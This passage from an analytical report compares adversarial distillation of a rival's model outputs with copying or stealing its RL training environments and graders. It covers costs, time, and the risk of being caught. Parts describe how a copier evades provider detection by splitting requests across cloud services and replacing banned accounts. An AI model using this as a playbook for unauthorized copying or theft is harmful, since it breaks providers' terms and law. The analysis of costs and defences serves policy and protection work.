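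Tasks written by the rival's model remain usable after the copier loses access, unlike a grader that runs on that model. Writing twenty thousand tasks might take a few tens of thousands of requests, while grading every attempt in a long RL run takes millions. But the answers supplied with the tasks may be wrong. If Claude wrote the square-root problem from earlier and gave the answer as 0, the grader would reward every attempt that didn't check for false roots. The copier can reduce such errors by having other models or people solve each task without seeing the answer.

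The new tasks also wouldn't be copies of Anthropic's. Claude can write a plausible problem about shipping cartons without having any record of the environments it trained in. A copier that rebuilds environments this way gets help from a strong model, but not Anthropic's collection.

### A borrowed judge or a stolen grader

Paying a rival's model to grade a training run the size of R1-Zero's would probably cost less than many contracts with an environment vendor. That run included about 5.3 million attempts. If each were 6,000 tokens long, the grader would process about 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $95,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Long agent tasks would cost more to grade because each attempt can be many times longer.

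The larger problem is that each of those 5.3 million requests would show the provider some of the copier's work, including what it was training its model to do and how well the model was doing. If the provider closed the accounts halfway through, the copier would need another judge, which might score the same answers differently.

A stolen grader runs without sending requests to the rival, so the rival can't see the copier using it. But the copier must first steal it, and stealing a company's files is a much clearer offence than breaking a service's terms. If investigators found the files, they would also have better evidence than a pattern of suspicious traffic.

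How accurate a stolen grader is depends on the task. For a software bug, the grader is a set of tests that a computer can run, so it would grade the copier's model the same way it graded the rival's, with the same flaws. For the carton task, the copier would get only the rubric and would still need a model to read each report and assign points. It might end up using the rival's model for this.

Anthropic doesn't say how accurately Claude graded DeepSeek's answers. Accuracy matters most for hard tasks. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones. If the copier's model succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 good ones and 950 bad ones. The judge passes 45 of the good ones and about 48 of the bad ones, so more than half of the rewarded attempts are bad. If the model succeeded 50% of the time, about 5% of the rewarded attempts would be bad.

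Training can still work if the judge's mistakes are random. A good attempt is still far more likely to earn a reward than a bad one, so the updates improve the model on average, but it needs more attempts to learn the same thing. Consistent mistakes are much worse because the model learns to exploit them, as it would with the careless freight rubric described earlier.

| | Rival's model as judge | Stolen grader |
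|---|---|---|
| Cost of each mark | A fee that grows with the length of the attempt | Little for tests; a rubric still needs a judging model |
| Exposure | The provider can see every request | None while grading, but the theft may leave evidence |
| Accuracy | Depends on the model and the rubric | The same as the rival's for tests; depends on the judging model for a rubric |
| If access ends | Grading stops | Nothing changes |

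### Mixed supplies

A copier can combine these sources, as the vendors do. Dagher writes that vendors now use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, and that Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its employees. A Chinese lab that buys an environment may therefore get tasks or grades that came partly from an American model, even if the lab never sent that model a request.

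A lab that buys an environment may also use it for imitation. Brown suggests having a large model attempt the tasks and fine-tuning a smaller model on the best attempts. If the large model belongs to a rival that hasn't given permission, this is adversarial distillation, with the bought grader selecting the training examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in fine-tuning on examples than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to get working.

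## Which route gives more capability for the same effort?

Nobody has published an experiment comparing the two routes on equal budgets at the scale of a leading model. A ranking therefore has to combine published prices with small experiments, and depends on what counts as effort and as gain.

### Effort and gain

Effort here means four costs: getting the traces or environments, the computing power to train on them, the engineers' work, and the risk of getting caught. Gain means improvement over what the copier could have reached without the rival's material. As a ratio,

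$$\text{return} = \frac{S_{\text{copied}} - S_{\text{alone}}}{A + C + E + pL}$$

where the two $S$ terms are the copier's scores with and without the rival's material, $A$ is the cost of acquisition, $C$ the computing power, $E$ the engineering, $p$ the chance of getting caught, and $L$ the loss if that happens.

The gain from copying a rival depends heavily on the score a developer would reach without the rival's material. If a start-up would reach 58% on a test with a free, downloadable teacher and 60% with Claude's traces, then copying Claude gained it 2 points, even if its model began at 20%.

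The last term could become the largest. CNAS proposes sanctions in stages, starting with sanctions on companies that resell access and a ban on providing American AI services to the accused developers. If the developers continued, the government would block their dealings with the American financial system. If that cost a lab a hypothetical $500 million, a 1% chance of it would add $5 million to the effort.

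Both routes require engineering, but the sums below leave it out because it is the hardest cost to estimate. Nathan Lambert notes in his February 2026 Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason. RL needs sandbox and training software like that which Prime Intellect had to write for INTELLECT-3.

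### A worked example

If each trace has 10,000 tokens and the rival charges $25 per million output tokens, a trace costs $0.25. That length is at the bottom of Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The price is high but realistic, since xAI charged $15 for Grok 4 in August 2025. At $0.25 each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost $37,500, and the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax would cost $3.25 million. These totals exclude the cost of prompts, which can be substantial in long coding sessions.

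The copier also has to train on the traces. Lu estimates that fine-tuning an 8B model on 2 million examples takes about as much computing power as the 17,920 GPU-hours of RL in the Qwen3 experiment. That is about half a GPU-minute per example, or $0.03 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A 40B model would need roughly five times as much computing power per example.

For the other route, this comparison assumes 10,000 tasks at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), a post by the founders of Mechanize, estimates the compute cost at $2,400 per task. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task for one training run. They then multiply by five because labs use the same tasks in several research and production runs. One run on all 10,000 tasks would therefore cost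 $4.8 million in compute, and five runs would cost $24 million.

| | Acquisition | Training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 traces | $37,500 | $4,000 to $20,000 | $42,000 to $58,000 |
| 13 million traces | $3.25 million | $0.35 to $1.75 million | $3.6 to $5.0 million |
| 10,000 bought tasks, one run | $2 to $20 million | $4.8 million | $6.8 to $24.8 million |
| 10,000 bought tasks, five runs | $2 to $20 million | $24 million | $26 to $44 million |
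| 10,000 stolen tasks, one run | None | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| 10,000 stolen tasks, five runs | None | $24 million | $24 million |

A thief avoids buying the training tasks but still has to pay for all the computing power. Over five training runs, this cuts the total cost by 8% to 45%, depending on the price of the tasks. If getting caught would cost $500 million, a 0.4% chance of being caught would cancel the saving on the cheapest tasks, and a 4% chance would cancel it on the most expensive.

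### Assumptions that reverse the order

Traces are cheaper in this example, but the compute estimate for the environments is shaky. Erdil and colleagues wrote that attempts at leading labs' tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they got their figure of 500,000 by assuming that length would grow fivefold in a year. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 attempts per problem for R1-Zero. They also price every token at the full retail rate, which is fair for a lab that could otherwise have sold the capacity to customers but too high for one with idle chips. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, and its argument for paying more for tasks depends on compute being expensive.

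Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A run might have 100 steps with 100 attempts in each, but labs normally spread those 10,000 attempts over many tasks. A reader's objection that this total makes the estimate ten to a hundred times too low therefore doesn't apply to the cost of a single task.

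INTELLECT-3 provides a real-world check. It used 512 chips for two months, or about 737,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $2.2 million at $3 per GPU-hour. That is about $30 for each of its roughly 73,000 problems, even counting the fine-tuning and side experiments. Many of those problems were much shorter than the agent tasks Erdil and colleagues have in mind.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except where stated, the tasks cost $200 each and the copier trains on them once.

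| Changed assumption | 13 million traces | 10,000 tasks | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $6.8 million | Traces |
| Tasks cost $2,000 each | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $24.8 million | Traces |
| The copier steals the tasks | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $4.8 million | About equal |
| Attempts average 100,000 tokens | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $3.0 million | Environments |
| 16 attempts per task | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $3.2 million | Environments |
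| Traces average 25,000 tokens | $9.0 to $12.5 million | $6.8 million | Environments |
| Traces cost a tenth of the list price | $0.7 to $2.1 million | $6.8 million | Traces |
| Free mathematics problems, $30 of compute each | $3.6 to $5.0 million | $0.3 million | Environments |

The discount on traces is plausible. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who offer American models to developers in China at deep discounts, though the one-tenth figure in the table is only a guess.

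None of these changes makes 10,000 tasks as cheap as 150,000 traces, but a copier doesn't need 10,000 tasks. The Envs-FORGE experiments raised a model's score on command-line tasks by 9.2 points with 100 environments. At $200 to buy each task and $480 to train on it, 100 tasks would cost $68,000, close to the cost of the smaller set of traces. But the model already solved 40% of the test tasks before this training, so a weaker one might have gained much less.

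On price alone, therefore, neither route is clearly better. Which one is cheaper can change with the length of the attempts, the number of tasks the copier uses or the price it pays for traces.

### What similar computing power bought in mathematics

Lu's figures come closest to an equal-effort comparison. RL brought the small Qwen3 model to 67.6% on AIME 2024. Lu expects that fine-tuning a similar model on 2 million traces, which takes similar computing power, would bring it to about 70%, up from 60% with 400,000 traces.

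The two methods get roughly the same results for the same computing power. But Lu used a free, published collection of traces from a downloadable model. Someone copying a closed model would pay $0.25 for each of the additional 1.6 million traces, or $400,000, plus about $43,000 to train on them. The RL run would cost about $54,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, and mathematics problems are free. Distillation would therefore cost about eight times as much as RL for the last ten points. That factor is rough because the two models had different starting scores and the 70% is an extrapolation, but RL would probably still be cheaper with better figures.

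For the early gains, the order is different, because each doubling of the number of traces adds about the same amount, a little over 4 points. If that trend held, going from 150,000 to 300,000 traces would cost $37,500. Going from 6.5 million to 13 million would cost about $1.6 million for the same 4 points. (The trend can't hold for long, because scores stop at 100%.)

RL has diminishing returns too. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, describes its RL gains as log-linear, meaning that each equal gain multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor. A copier gets the most from its budget by switching from traces to RL when the next few points would take more resources to gain from traces than from RL. For a model like Lu's, this may happen after tens or hundreds of thousands of traces, well below the numbers Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

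### Four kinds of copier

A small lab with little computing power will usually do better with reasoning traces than with training environments. For $100,000, it could buy 400,000 traces, the number that brought Lu's model to 60%, whereas the same money would pay for RL on only about 200 long agent tasks, even if the tasks were free. But the lab hardly needs a rival's model to get useful traces. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the builders of the best open collections of reasoning traces have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better. If a free teacher is nearly as good, adversarial distillation gives a small lab very little extra ability and adds legal risk.

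A fast follower has a strong base model, working RL software and too few chips, which roughly describes the leading Chinese labs. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for such a lab, because the provider's chips generate the text and the lab pays only for what it uses. RL offers no such shortcut, because the lab's own model has to attempt the tasks. A fast follower therefore gets more from its next dollar by buying traces, until the returns fall off. After that, environments become more useful, especially for office work, where public tasks are scarce.

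The evidence on how much fast followers have gained is thin and contradictory. Kourabi and Patel believe that bought environments were very important for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, and argues that it matters less as RL contributes more of the final performance. These views are compatible, and both would make environments more valuable than distillation to a follower that has the chips to use them. The newsletter Interconnected predicts that losing access to distillation would hurt independent labs most and large technology companies less, because the large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos.

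A lab whose model is as capable as its rival's has little to gain from the rival's traces, because its own model can write traces of similar quality. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling any other company's model, and reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. A well-resourced lab can evidently become strong in mathematics and coding this way. But Microsoft did not train a second version with distilled data, so it is unknown whether a rival's traces would have produced these scores sooner or raised them.

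Environments would help a lab level with its rival more, though not mainly by saving money. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Getting 10,000 tasks for free would save a lab with that budget at most 2% of it. The lab would gain more from the rival's training records, which could spare it many failed runs.

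The fourth copier wants one narrow skill. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model enters a new area, and cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A few thousand expert solutions, at $0.25 each in the example, can give the copier's model its first successes. Building a good physics environment would require physicists to write problems and check the grading.

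Barber and Denain's interviews support using traces when good solutions are easy to get but reliable grading is hard. Copying environments can be the better route when a program can check the result. A copier that wants its model to improve at repairing a particular kind of software fault might do better with 100 well-made tasks than with traces, and it could keep training on them after its model had matched the rival's.

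### Whether the routes complement each other

In the small-model experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation followed by RL did best. The cost of long agent tasks is a reason to expect the same for large models. At Erdil and colleagues' prices, one attempt costs $7.50. If the copier's model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it needs an average of 135 attempts to get one useful group, at a cost of about $1,010. At a 2% success rate, it needs 88 attempts, which cost $660. Doubling the success rate would therefore save about $3.5 million over 10,000 such groups.

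The 150,000 traces cost $37,500, so they would pay for themselves if they cut the RL bill of roughly $10 million by 0.4%. No experiment shows how much they would raise the success rate on such tasks, but the required improvement is so small that they are probably worth buying for a copier whose model rarely succeeds.

Environments can also make traces more useful. Lambert says that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and that getting them is often the hardest part today, especially prompts with environments that suit later RL. A lab that has copied a rival's environments already has such prompts. It can send them to a teacher model, use the environments' graders to discard failed traces, and then reuse the same tasks for RL.

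Once the copier's model succeeds often, the traces lose most of this value. At a success rate of 5%, almost every group contains a success, so a better starting point would save very few attempts, though the model might learn more from each group. The copier might also get its first successes from a free teacher or from easier tasks. According to the essay on beren.io, a lack of first successes rarely holds RL back. If that is right, a rival's traces are worth much less than $3.5 million.

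Using both routes therefore helps a copier most when it is behind, and an already strong lab can do without one of them, as Microsoft did.

A lab could combine the routes more closely by using the rival's model as the grader, but Lambert says Chinese labs can't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable this way. In the worked example, 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts each would require the grader to process 640,000 attempts, or 320 billion tokens. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, grading would cost $0.96 million and add a fifth to the $4.8 million training bill. A model priced at $15 per million would double the bill. Cost could therefore rule out the strongest models as graders, but not cheaper ones.

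### Exposure

A lab can hide its model's reasoning, but it has to show customers the answers they pay for, such as a proof, repaired code or a finished report, and a rival can buy those too. It doesn't have to show customers its training environments, although a vendor that supplies them may also sell them to others. The lab can keep the environments on its own machines and limit access to the staff who need them, without users of the finished model noticing.

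A copier can also collect outputs through services that the lab doesn't control. CNAS explains that when someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. If a copier spreads its requests over several such services, each company sees only part of the campaign.

Bans help less when accounts are easy to replace. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost. But Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so a provider can sometimes interrupt a campaign while the data is still needed.

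A lab can lose its environments all at once. One departing employee or careless vendor could expose thousands of tasks, and the lab couldn't take them back by closing an account. It might never find out, because the copier doesn't have to contact the lab again, and the lab can't tell from a model which tasks it was trained on.

### Time

A copier can collect traces quickly. Anthropic's September report attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days. The INTELLECT-3 project took two months, even though its tasks were already available. For a lab with a release date a few weeks away, traces may be the only practical choice.

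Traces also go out of date, because they record what one teacher could do when the copier queried it, and a stronger teacher may appear a month later. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that it expected the old model's text to be less useful. A teacher can also arrive too late to be used. Lambert judges that Fable 5 came too late to have been used to train Kimi K3, despite the American government's claim that Moonshot distilled it for that purpose.

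A copier can keep using an environment to train later models until they solve its tasks almost every time, which spreads the purchase price over several runs. A task that costs $2,000 and is used in five runs costs $400 per run, slightly less than the $480 of compute that each run needs. Kourabi and Patel say that the copies of websites used to train agents are one-time purchases at about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them.

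But this advantage may not last long. Erdil and colleagues count research runs among their five uses, so five uses don't imply five generations of models. Tasks can also stop being useful quickly. On the planning tasks that suited DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, GPT-5 was already near the 70% success rate at which a lab might drop a task, although the two models came out within two months of each other. A follower might get a year or more of use from a collection that the leader has nearly finished with, while a lab level with the leader might get only months.

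Even those months can matter. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, to post-training on an unchanged base model. If so, a lab that copied a good set of environments could use them in its next release without waiting for a new base model.

### What a lab should protect first

A lab should protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces, before its traces or environments. A thief with the weights could run the finished model without training anything, and could also get the token probabilities that let on-policy distillation use so little compute. CNAS writes that American companies have already invested heavily in protecting weights.

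After the weights, the lab should secure its environments, graders and training records, mainly because doing so has little effect on anyone else, whereas every way of protecting the outputs affects customers to some extent. The lab can limit access by project, keep the answers and grading code separate from the task descriptions, and give each vendor only the part of the collection it needs.

Simulated office software, well-tested rubrics and tasks built from private code deserve more protection than mathematics and programming problems, which have good public substitutes. Records of past experiments deserve the most protection because they contain the results of hundreds of training runs, which even a well-funded rival can't order the way it can order new tasks.

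Exclusive contracts make sense only for the small part of the collection where a good substitute would take many months to make. Exclusivity costs 4 to 5 times the ordinary price, so buying it for all 10,000 tasks in the example would add between $6 million and $80 million, and a rival could still pay another vendor to build something similar. For the other tasks, the lab should accept that its competitors may buy the same product.

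A lab can limit access to its training environments first and still spend most of its budget on detecting bulk collection of its outputs, because access limits are cheap. The main objection to this order is that public accusations mostly concern outputs, not stolen environments. That is a good reason to spend more on protecting outputs, but it doesn't justify leaving the environments open.

That detection will work better if companies cooperate, since a copier can split its requests among them. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so they can find matches without sharing the prompts. It also wants the government to confirm that these exchanges don't break competition or privacy law, because legal uncertainty now slows the exchanges down.

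A lab should put its most restrictive measures on the few skills that a rival can't get elsewhere and that would be dangerous if misused. Hiding the full reasoning is worthwhile for long, difficult tasks, where OpenAI's study found some advantage in having the exact trace. For ordinary mathematics, a free teacher model may be as useful as the lab's own, so making the answers worse for every customer would protect almost nothing.
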